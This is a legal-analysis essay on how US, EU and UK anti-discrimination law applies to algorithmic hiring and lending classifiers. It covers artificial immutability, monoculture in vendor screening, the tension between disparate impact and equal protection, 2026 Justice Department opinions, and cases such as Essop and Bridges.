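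Artificial immutability, Wachter's term for traits that people cannot in practice change or control when an algorithm judges them, has five sources. An applicant may not know the criterion (opacity). She may know it only roughly, as when a bank tells her that her online friends count but not which ones or how much (vagueness). The criterion may change before she can adapt to it (instability). It may depend on things she does without choosing or noticing, such as eye movements during a video interview (involuntariness and invisibility). Or it may be a pattern that has no name or meaning in ordinary life, so that she could not aim for it even if the company published it (lack of a social concept). Wachter therefore argues that transparency alone is not enough, since an applicant who finds out that software tracks her eyes still can't control how they move.

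Under the resulting legal test, a court would first ask whether people can control the criterion. If they can't, because it is inborn or artificially immutable, the company would have to justify using it, as an airline can justify requiring pilots to have good eyesight. If they can, the court would ask whether it is reasonable to expect them to change. An employer may expect a worker to dress a certain way, but not to give up her religion.

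Wachter leaves most questions of justification to be settled case by case, but suggests building on a "right to reasonable inferences" she proposed earlier with Brent Mittelstadt. Under this right, a company would have to show in advance that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that its data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences about themselves.

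The pymetrics applicants would probably qualify. They knew they were playing games, but a player could hardly work out which of thousands of small actions counted, and each client's model could weigh them differently. Dog owners are a less clear case. The criterion is artificially immutable if a lender secretly marks them down, but if the lender announces the rule and sticks to it, owning a dog is a choice, and the question is whether a lender may reasonably expect someone to give up a pet. The same people could qualify at one company and not at another, which is unlike anything in the current statutes.

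### Should the law protect every grouping?

Extending protection this far might weaken it for the people who need it most. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, argue that an algorithm should be judged by whether its use worsens or reduces existing racial inequality. They consider equal error rates between racial groups insufficient, because a model that treats groups equally can leave an unequal society unchanged. On that view, people overcharged because of their browser may have a consumer complaint, but not one comparable to that of Duke Power's Black workers. Banks and colleagues take machine-made groups more seriously, but they too want to avoid "flattening the distinctive history and status of established protected classes".

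Courts could protect more groups without treating them all alike. The European Court of Human Rights already demands very weighty reasons for distinctions based on ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, and is less strict about most others. Legislatures can also protect groups that have no long history of oppression. In 2008 the United States prohibited employers and health insurers from using genetic information, although people with a genetic predisposition to an illness had not been a traditionally stigmatised group. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius add that the two kinds of harm overlap, since a practice that makes poor people pay more will often hurt ethnic minorities as well. These are good replies about legal standards, but the same judges and investigators would still have to divide their time among more kinds of claims.

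More basically, all prediction sorts people. A court could not extend disparate impact law to every grouping, because the people a model rejects are a group with a selection rate of zero. Courts would also face too many disparities that arose by chance. A company that holds 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each applicant can form nearly 500,000 groups of people who share two of them. Even if none of those facts affected the decision, about 25,000 of the groups would show a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level. The Missouri court's fear of permutation and combination is reasonable here, although it was a poor reason to turn away five Black women.

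Wachter's theory avoids this problem because it depends on control rather than on a gap between groups. It allows sorting as long as the company can justify the criterion, so its results depend almost entirely on justification. For example, people have limited control over their talent for mathematics, but few would object to an engineering firm that selects for it. The theory would also reverse a basic assumption of private hiring by requiring employers to give a reason for their criteria. As Wachter acknowledges, many scholars think a private employer does no legal wrong by choosing people according to their star sign or a liking for purple shoelaces.

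That might be a better rule, but it is closer to a general duty to decide reasonably than to a ban on discrimination. An applicant with a unique pattern of mouse movements would have as strong a claim as one who shared the pattern with a thousand others.

### Rejected by every employer

Some people have no known trait in common except that they get the same result wherever they apply. Suppose two employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, both will reject 16% of the people who apply to both. If they use the same model with the same threshold, both will reject 40%. Each employer still passes 60% of its applicants, and may pass protected groups at the same rate, so the difference does not appear in either employer's own figures.

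Measuring it requires records that follow the same person between employers. Bommasani and colleagues had such records for more than 500,000 people who had applied through pymetrics at least twice. If k positions reject shares q₁, q₂, … qₖ of their applicants and decide independently, the share of people rejected by all of them should be

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all four. At the vendor's average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% would be rejected from all four if the decisions were independent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 by the same rough calculation. Frequent applicants may choose stricter positions, which would make the average misleading, but the study used each position's own rejection rate and still found more people rejected everywhere than independent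 decisions would produce.

Identical models explain little of this excess. Only 142 pairs of employers shared a model, and very few people applied to both employers in a pair. Most of the excess probably comes from different models that give similar weight to the same stored game results. Changing vendors might not solve the problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies can also reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or an underlying model.

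*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. Suppose 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, and the employers take turns hiring the best remaining candidate. Someone the first employer passes over can still get a job once higher-ranked candidates have been hired. Ten people end up without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking, though probably not the same ten, since a shared ranking always leaves out the bottom ten. The example shows that one rejection need not mean rejection everywhere, but it fits pymetrics badly because the vendor recommended applicants who scored above a fixed 0.5. Someone below that score did not move up when others found work.

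Disparate treatment and disparate impact cover people whom every model rejects only if the rejections are connected to a protected characteristic, and these people could include each race, sex and age group in its usual proportion. A claimant also has to challenge a particular employer's practice. If ten employers reject her, each can truthfully say that it rejected her once and had nothing to do with the other nine rejections. The vendor connects the rejections, but treating it as the employers' agent, as Mobley asks the court to do with Workday, would make it liable only for discrimination that the statutes already forbid.

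Wachter cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer may be no moral concern in itself, but that the same arbitrariness across many employers needs a justification because it can shut someone out altogether. The pymetrics study cannot establish how many of the rejections it examined were arbitrary, because it had no measure of who would have done the jobs well.

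Federal agencies would also have difficulty finding these people. Employers file workforce reports that contain only totals, so nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can contain one person's results from many employers.

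## Whether correcting for group disparities is itself discrimination

If a company learns that its classifier passes 30% of group A and 20% of group B, it has a legal reason to change the classifier, because members of B could sue for disparate impact. But if it changes the classifier so that more members of B pass, members of A who now fail could sue for disparate treatment. Title VII allows both claims. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause also forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts hold the federal government to the same standard. The Supreme Court increasingly treats government decisions that take race into account as suspect, even when they are meant to help a disadvantaged group. Some lawyers conclude that disparate impact law is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to take race into account.

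### Washington v. Davis and Ricci v. DeStefano

In Washington v. Davis (1976), Black applicants challenged a verbal test that the Washington, D.C., police department used to choose recruits. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court held that a neutral rule does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another, and that the challenger must show a discriminatory purpose behind the rule. The Court feared that ruling otherwise would cast doubt on a wide range of tax, welfare and licensing laws. So if a city used the classifier in the screening example, members of B would need a statute such as Title VII to challenge its effects.

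Davis did not settle what happens when an employer acts on race to obey such a statute, a question that arose in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratio for Black candidates was 0.54, worse than in the screening example, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate impact suit, the city threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

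Five justices agreed with the plaintiffs. The city had rejected the exam results because of the race of the people who scored highest, and its good intentions did not change that. An employer may reject results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were enough for a prima facie case. But the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had turned down an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative, and it lacked strong evidence of either.

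Under this rule, the company in the screening example could not discard its results and screen everyone again solely because the impact ratio was 0.67. It would need strong evidence of a flaw serious enough to make the company lose a lawsuit, such as proof that supervisors had underrated B's good workers. The Court allowed employers more freedom before they give a test, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

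Justice Scalia joined the majority but also wrote a separate opinion that no other justice joined. He wrote that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers must look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not make employers do so either. He thought the Court had only postponed a "war between disparate impact and equal protection". He suggested that treating disparate impact as a tool for exposing intentional discrimination might be one way to avoid it.

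### The Harvard case and Callais

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a government may use race only when doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Harvard is private, but it takes federal money, and the Court holds that such institutions violate Title VI when they do something that would violate the Equal Protection Clause. Justice Gorsuch linked Title VI's ban to Title VII's matching provisions. The Court still allowed race-conscious remedies for specific, identified discrimination that violated the law. That exception might help an employer that can prove its own past discrimination, but not one that simply wants a more diverse workforce.

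Lower courts had found that Louisiana's congressional map, which had one majority-Black district, probably violated the Voting Rights Act by diluting Black votes. The state added a second such district, and non-Black voters challenged it in Louisiana v. Callais. Congress had amended the relevant section of the Act in 1982 so that claimants could win by showing discriminatory results, without proving purpose. In April 2026, the Supreme Court held that the section applies only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, and that the section had not justified the second district. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the majority was turning an effects test into a purpose test. Five weeks later, in an unsigned order, a majority of the Court referred for the first time to "our colorblind Constitution".

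Callais does not change the employment and housing statutes, but Banks and colleagues think courts could extend its reasoning to them. The Voting Rights Act contained perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to consider racial effects. If that instruction could not justify race-conscious action, they see little reason to expect that other statutes could. The Court could reinterpret those statutes, as it did the Voting Rights Act, without striking them down. This risk seems greater for the Fair Housing Act, where disparate impact rests on judges' reading of general words, than for Title VII, where Congress wrote the claim into the text in 1991.

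### The Justice Department's argument against disparate impact

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has already proposed such a reinterpretation of Title VII in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on June 9. It begins with the incentives employers face, arguing that nearly every employer is at risk because nearly every hiring criterion has a disparate impact on some group. An employer that wants to validate a classifier statistically under the Uniform Guidelines must document 34 "essential" items.

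In the screening example, the company could pay for a validation study and perhaps defend it in court for years, or it could pass 250 applicants from each group and probably avoid a lawsuit from B. Passing equal numbers would cause 50 members of A to lose their places because of their group. The government could not order the company to do this, and the lawyers argue that it may not produce the same result indirectly by threatening employers with liability. They add that in Inclusive Communities, the Supreme Court warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough for liability.

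To avoid this problem, the Office reads Title VII as forbidding only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. To establish business necessity, an employer then need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the Office presumes that common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. The company in the screening example could say that it wants good workers and that its classifier predicts who they are. That defence would probably succeed whether B's base rate was really lower or supervisors had underrated B. Even the two-clue model based on address and schooling might pass, because its scores correlate with recorded success.

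A claimant would also have to prove that the classifier itself caused the disparity, and allege specific facts supporting this in her first complaint. Rerunning the classifier would not be enough, because the Office does not count disparities caused by outside factors. If the company blamed a difference in base rates, she would have to show that the gap came from the company's own labels or design, and she would seldom have the evidence. Someone like Mobley, who had no selection rates when he sued Workday, might not get past the first stage.

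Finally, she would have to offer an alternative that serves the employer "just as well", including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses. The second model described earlier, which passes 270 members of A and 230 of B, seems to qualify, since it makes as many correct decisions as the company's model. But the two models disagree about 60 people, so chance could shift the difference in their number of correct decisions by about 15 either way. The company could therefore argue that the second model might be up to three quarters of a percentage point less accurate on new applicants. A larger test would narrow this range but could not prove that the two models are equally accurate.

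Under these rules, a disparity that a classifier produced unintentionally would almost never be unlawful. The Office still accepts statistics as evidence of intent, but the usual statistics provide little such evidence when a model does not receive race as an input, as discussed under pattern-or-practice claims.

The rules are hard to reconcile with Title VII. Presuming that a practice is job-related shifts to claimants a burden that the 1991 Act places on employers. The presumption covers, among other requirements, high school graduation, a requirement the Supreme Court struck down in Griggs. The Office fairly replies that the facts of Griggs, including the timing of the tests, suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, but the Court's ruling did not rely on such intent. The constitutional argument is also weaker for sex than for race, because courts scrutinise sex classifications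 less strictly, yet the Office's rules cover both. The opinion expressly leaves out age, so it does not address the age claims against Workday.

### What the opinion binds, and the second opinion on credit

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Courts do not have to follow it. A rejected applicant from B can still sue under the ordinary three-step test, and states can still enforce their own statutes.

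On June 30 the EEOC rescinded its nearly forty-year-old guidance on when employers may adopt voluntary affirmative action plans. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that this does not overturn the two Supreme Court decisions that allow some such plans, Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987). Under those decisions, a plan must correct a clear imbalance in the workforce, be temporary, and not unnecessarily harm other workers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which welcomes the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims. Such a case would put the constitutional question directly before a court.

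The second opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (June 12, 2026), concludes that the Act does not create such liability. It relies mainly on the Act's wording, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. The employment statutes also forbid actions that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court relied on those phrases when it allowed disparate impact claims under those statutes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no similar phrase. Federal agencies and some lower courts had accepted such claims under the Act since the 1970s because of its legislative history. In 2018, when courts still deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations, the Office had informally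 advised that this reading was reasonable.

This argument is stronger than the one about Title VII because the Office does not have to overcome an express disparate impact provision. The Office accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral criterion because it expects the criterion to track race. Hazen Paper left the same exception open in employment law. The FTC, which requested the opinion, has said it will no longer pursue disparate impact claims in any context. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's matching change to its lending rules took effect on July 21, though Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

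### The former officials' reply

A group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, answered the June 9 opinion on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's summary, they said Title VII has never been only about motive, since its 1964 text already covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They argue that the majority in Ricci had resolved the conflict between disparate treatment and disparate impact, and that the Justice Department relied instead on an opinion Scalia wrote only for himself. In their view, Callais concerned deliberate racial redistricting and provides no basis for narrowing employment law. They also say the Department identified no evidence that disparate impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions.

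The objections about text and precedent are strong, but the one about evidence is only partly right. Some of the lenders whom Black and colleagues interviewed searched for less exclusionary models because of legal risk, so the law does lead firms to look at group outcomes. But these lenders mostly dropped inputs and retrained models, which is quite different from filling a quota. The strength of the constitutional argument therefore depends on whether a court would consider such changes racial decisions.

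### What a developer may change

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) argues that courts are likely to treat most methods for making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, and to apply strict scrutiny when governments use them. Pauline Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) replies that a court should first ask whether a particular method discriminates against anyone. Kim argues that awareness of race does not by itself make a method discriminatory, and that the schemes the Supreme Court has struck down applied race to individuals mechanically and consistently favoured one group. Both articles came out before the 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*.

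Recording outcomes by race is the safest step. Pauline Kim notes that employers and governments routinely collect this information without legal trouble. Ho and Xiang worry less about whether measurement is legal than about organisations ignoring disparities to avoid risk. Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) reports that this was already happening, and that people who check algorithms for bias rarely have demographic data outside fields where the law requires companies to collect it. The risk grows once a company acts on what it finds, because the measurements can then serve as evidence of why it changed the model.

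Suppose the company finds that address causes much of the gap and stops using it. Pauline Kim thinks this is lawful if the designers have a substantive reason, such as that the input is irrelevant to the job or reflects past discrimination. The designers have a good reason in the two-clue model, because address doesn't help predict ability once group membership is known. Kim is less sure about software that automatically removes correlated inputs until the disparity disappears, since the designers then seem to want equal numbers for their own sake. Ho and Xiang agree that methods that don't use race directly carry less legal risk, but warn that a court may still treat them as affirmative action if the motive was racial. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats any neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

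Reweighting changes how much each past record counts in training. Suppose the company has records of 1,000 past employees from each group, and supervisors rated 300 in A and 200 in B as successes. The developers could count each of B's successes as 1.25 people and each of its failures as about 0.94, and adjust A's records in the opposite direction. Both groups would then have a 25% success rate in the weighted data. The finished model would not receive an applicant's race.

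If the company knows that supervisors underrated B, Pauline Kim's reasoning supports the change, because applicants from A have no right to benefit from biased ratings. If the base rates really differ, the same weights make accurate records less accurate, and their only apparent purpose is equal numbers. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following Ricci's reasoning could view retraining on reweighted data as discrimination.

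Ho and Xiang add that using race only in training often gives a worse combination of accuracy and fairness than using it openly. They imagine a technology company that gives applicants credit for elective computer science courses. Minority students have taken fewer of these courses, partly because they felt alienated in them, so course counts are a poor predictor of how well they would do the job. A model that does not receive race gives the courses the same weight for everyone and rejects good minority applicants. A model that receives race can give the courses less weight for those applicants, which makes it fairer and more accurate. Because strict scrutiny requires narrow tailoring, the methods that look safest to a lawyer may be the hardest to justify under it.

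The search for a less discriminatory alternative depends on whether the law lets a company consider disparities when choosing between equally accurate models. Pauline Kim argues that because many models can be equally accurate, which is called model multiplicity, no single correct model exists before anyone considers race. Computer scientists have also found that removing one person from the training data can change the decision about someone else. A rejected applicant from group A therefore cannot easily show that she would have passed if the company had ignored race.

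That argument works well when the company compares several models before it adopts one. It is weaker if the company already uses the first model and then switches to the second, because 30 identifiable members of A would have passed if it had not switched. But they differ from the firefighters in Ricci, who had spent months preparing for an exam the city had announced. Pauline Kim considers this difference a reason to read Ricci narrowly, as do Ho and Xiang.

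Parents Involved v. Seattle (2007) is another obstacle. Seattle used race as a tiebreaker for places at popular schools, favouring students who would bring a school closer to the district's racial balance. The Supreme Court rejected this even though it could help students of any race. Seattle looked at each student's race to decide where that student would go. A company that breaks a tie between two models by comparing their racial gaps may seem to be doing the same thing, but the model it chooses treats all applicants with the same inputs alike. That difference is probably the best argument that the company's choice is lawful, though the argument would fail if courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's view that a racial purpose is enough.

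The Office's position also puts employers in an odd situation. It treats a company's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less exclusionary model as grounds for inferring discrimination. But under the same position, a company that adopts the model to reduce the disparity discriminates against the 30 members of A. The company would be safe only if it had some other reason to prefer that model.

Separate thresholds are the clearest case. The company could keep its classifier and lower the pass mark for B until 300 of B's applicants pass. Ho and Xiang compare this to the University of Michigan's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, which the Supreme Court struck down in Gratz v. Bollinger (2003). The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans employers from adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race. Pauline Kim agrees that separate thresholds are probably unlawful,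 but notes that a model that reads résumés might not count as a "test" under that ban.

She does defend some models that receive race as an input, such as one that weights the same fact differently for different groups because that fact predicts differently for each. Race alone does not decide the outcome in such a model, and some members of each group may gain while others lose. Manhart makes this defense hard to accept in employment law, because the Court refused to let an employer use sex even though it made predictions more accurate.

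Ho and Xiang propose a way to justify such corrections even if they count as affirmative action. Courts have sometimes let governments favour minority-owned firms when awarding contracts if studies gave a strong basis for concluding that discrimination had reduced those firms' share. By analogy, a public employer could measure how far its supervisors had underrated B and correct its model by that amount. In the earlier example, the employer would add back the 100 successes that supervisors had failed to record.

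The Harvard case and Callais leave some room for this, since both accept remedies for specific past discrimination. But the employer would need good independent evidence of how its past workers had performed. The method also does little about disparities that come from schools or housing, for which the employer is not responsible. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that if an agency trained a model on another organisation's biased data, the agency would struggle to show that it was itself responsible for the bias.

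### The suit against Colorado

A challenge to a Colorado law might have produced the first ruling on some of these questions. The law, enacted in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI claimed the law violated free speech, regulated business outside Colorado, was too vague, and violated equal protection. In its free speech claim, xAI treated developing a model as a form of expression. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), xAI argued that the state was forcing it to change its training data and instructions to match official views on fairness and race.

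The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI regulations, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued, on equal protection grounds alone, that the law compelled discrimination because companies could prevent a disparate impact only by adjusting their models according to race, sex and other characteristics. If courts accepted this argument, state disparate impact laws in general would be at risk, and so would Title VII as courts now apply it. The argument leaves out corrections that do not depend on an applicant's group, such as replacing a badly chosen target or discarding unreliable ratings.

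The Department also argued that the law authorised discrimination, because it exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Pauline Kim notes that courts have let employers recruit more widely for such reasons, since more competition does not by itself amount to disparate treatment. But lawful recruitment would hardly need an exemption from a ban on discrimination, so the Department has some reason to suspect that the exemption covered more than that.

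No judge has ruled on any of these arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused enforcement on April 27. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked for the pause, and Chung did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the pause as a court blocking the law. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate according to LawFuel, and the governor signed it on May 14. The National Law Review explains that once Colorado adopts rules for the replacement, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint.

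## European and British law: group disadvantage without an identified victim

The US Justice Department treats it as suspect when an employer acts on a group's results. European and British law requires courts to look at those results, and some countries let an organisation sue when nobody can name a victim. If the focus on individuals were the main reason American law struggles with classifiers, European and British law should handle them much better. It does make it easier to bring a claim and establish an initial case of discrimination, but claimants have much the same trouble with evidence and justification.

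### A rule that "would put" a group at a disadvantage

In the UK Supreme Court case *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), Lady Hale traces how the legal definition of indirect discrimination developed. A 1997 EU directive, limited to sex discrimination, defined it by whether a neutral rule disadvantaged "a substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The Race Directive of 2000 instead prohibits a neutral rule that "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage" compared with others, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Employment Equality Directive, also from 2000, uses the same definition for the characteristics it covers.

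The word "would" lets a claimant rely on what a rule is likely to do. This suits classifiers, because an expert could run a model on a sample of applicants and show a disparity before the model has rejected anyone.

The directives don't require the claimant to belong to the disadvantaged group. In CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, but within easy reach elsewhere. Anelia Nikolova, a shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma, could not read her meter. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could complain because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. When the model based on address and schooling has a threshold of 22%, 640 members of B fail, along with 40 members of A who live and studied in the same places. In an American disparate treatment case, the company could use those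 40 to help show that it ignored race, whereas under the reasoning in CHEZ they might be claimants themselves.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 focuses more on the individual. To count as indirect discrimination, a rule must put the group at a disadvantage and also put the claimant "at that disadvantage". The dispute in Essop was about what that phrase means.

### Suing without a complainant

Feryn, a Belgian company that installed garage doors, was looking for fitters. Its director said publicly that it could not hire workers of Moroccan origin because customers did not want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. Belgian law allowed the suit even without an identifiable complainant, according to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' press release *Les déclarations publiques par lesquelles un employeur fait savoir qu'il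 ne recrute* (2008).

The British and Irish governments intervened on the other side. They argued that an employer that had not acted on such a statement had not directly discriminated, and that a public body could not sue without an identifiable victim, as Personnel Today (2008) reported. The Court of Justice disagreed. In a passage quoted in Eurofound's *Landmark ECJ ruling on discriminatory recruitment policies* (2009), it reasoned that the directive could hardly produce an inclusive labour market if it applied only when an unsuccessful candidate sued. The director's statement would discourage people from applying, and was enough to require the company to prove that its hiring did not discriminate. Penalties had to be effective even without an identifiable victim, and could include an order to stop, publicity, or damages paid to the body that sued.

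In a second case, from Italy, a lawyer said on the radio that he would not want to hire gay people at his firm, although he was not recruiting at the time. An association of lawyers that defends LGBTI people sued him for damages. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Homophobic statements constitute discrimination in employment and occupation* (2020) explains that EU law allows but does not require Italy to let such an association sue when nobody can identify an injured person. The Employment Equality Directive, set out in the Court's *NH v Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020), requires states only to let associations act for or in support of a complainant, with that person's approval. So each country's law determines whether an association could sue on behalf of group B without identifying any of the 100 people who should have passed.

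Both cases concerned open refusals to hire, so the judges needed no statistics. In December 2020 a court in Bologna decided a case closer to the screening example. Trade unions challenged the ranking that Deliveroo, a food delivery company, had used to decide which couriers could book shifts first. Couriers lost ranking if they missed a shift or cancelled late, so the system penalised those on strike in the same way as those who simply failed to turn up. The court found indirect discrimination without an individual complainant and awarded the unions €50,000. It reasoned from how the ranking worked, which is possible when a rule is simple enough to state in a sentence. An association challenging a model with thousands of inputs would normally need selection rates by group.

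### Essop v Home Office

Home Office employees who wanted promotion to certain grades first had to pass a general test, the Core Skills Assessment. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists reported that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. These impact ratios are much lower than the 0.67 in the screening example. Chance would produce gaps that large about one time in a thousand, and nobody knew what caused them.

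Forty-nine employees who had failed the test brought claims, six of which served as test cases. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why their group did worse and that each of them had failed for that same reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Lady Hale pointed out that no definition of indirect discrimination, British or European, had ever required claimants to explain why their group was at a disadvantage. There is no generally accepted explanation of why women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, she wrote, but an employer that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage. The claimants had to show that their group failed disproportionately and that the test had caused their own failure.

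This ruling helps a claimant from group B a good deal. She doesn't have to work out whether the gap comes from biased labels, a proxy or a real difference in base rates, which is often impossible to tell from the employer's records. Her lawyers can leave that question until the employer tries to justify the classifier.

In 2016, the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan had criticised the Court of Appeal's ruling. In passages quoted by Zatz, Khaitan wrote of the "fundamentally group-oriented nature" of these claims and accused the court of "understanding the wrong in individualistic terms". If the wrong is leaving a whole group with worse chances, it makes little sense to ask each member why she failed. Zatz supports the same result, but because he thinks the statistics reveal injuries to individuals.

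The Home Office replied that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would benefit from the claims of those with a real grievance. It had a point, but the size of the problem depends on the actual pass rates, which the ratios leave out. If 90% of white candidates passed, about 36% of minority candidates did, and by the formula applied earlier to Griggs, 84% of the minority candidates' failures were excess. If only 10% of white candidates passed, the same ratio makes 6% of those failures excess.

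Lady Hale gave three answers. An employer may show that a particular claimant failed because he did not prepare, went to the wrong place or left the test unfinished. Such a claimant is also not in a comparable position to someone who did everything properly. Finally, the employer may still be able to justify the test. She therefore kept a causal link between the test and each person's failure, and reached the result Khaitan wanted without adopting all of his theory.

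Her answers would remove few of the 800 rejected members of B, because an applicant can't miss an assessment by oversleeping when a classifier reads her file. The company can show that a claimant scored below the threshold, but so did the other 799, and the low score is the disadvantage she complains of. All 800 could probably make the first showing, although only 100 of the rejections were excess.

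British law deals with some of this difficulty at the remedy stage. Tribunals commonly multiply the lost wages by the claimant's chance of getting the job, so a one-in-eight chance of $8,000 in wages is worth $1,000 instead of nothing. If the employer did not mean to discriminate, the tribunal must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it awards money. But employment tribunals have no equivalent of the American class action, so each of the 800 would have to file a claim, as the 49 did.

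### Bridges and the duty to check

The Equality Act also imposes a public sector equality duty, which applies before anyone has lost anything. It requires public authorities to have "due regard", in everything they do, to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

In Bridges v South Wales Police (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff, which compared the faces of people in the street with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it found that the police had breached the public sector equality duty. They had never checked, or had anyone independent check, whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had declined, for commercial reasons, to reveal its training data. The court found this understandable,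 but held that the police could not leave the duty to a supplier.

The police had records of the system's alerts, but these were not enough to determine whether it was biased. The system almost immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match, which protected their privacy but made bias harder to measure. If it scanned 10,000 people from one group and 1,000 from another, and wrongly flagged ten from each, the number of false alerts would be equal even though members of the second group faced ten times the risk of being wrongly flagged.

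Bridges won by proving that a check was missing, which is far easier than proving a disparity. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the technology for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. In 2023 it reported no significant differences by race or sex at the recommended setting, though at lower settings the system wrongly flagged Black people more often. But the duty governs how an authority decides, so an authority may still comply if it finds a disparity and has good reasons to carry on. The duty also doesn't cover private employers, except when they exercise public functions.

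### What a group focus leaves unsolved

Under EU law a claimant still has to show a big enough gap, and the Court of Justice has never said how big. In Seymour-Smith (1999), women challenged a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The court thought that gap too small on its face, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. Women were 89% as likely as men to meet the requirement, but 38% more likely to fail it (31.1% compared with 22.6%). In the screening example, the gap looks larger when measured by pass rates, since B's is a third lower than A's while its rejection rate is only 14% higher. A court with no settled measure could reasonably call either gap large or small.

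The employer can then argue that its rule is proportionate. European courts ask whether less harmful means exist and whether the harm is out of proportion to the aim. Title VII contains no such balancing step. A European judge could in principle reject a classifier that is slightly more accurate than its rivals but much harsher on B, but nobody can say in advance how much accuracy would justify how much exclusion.

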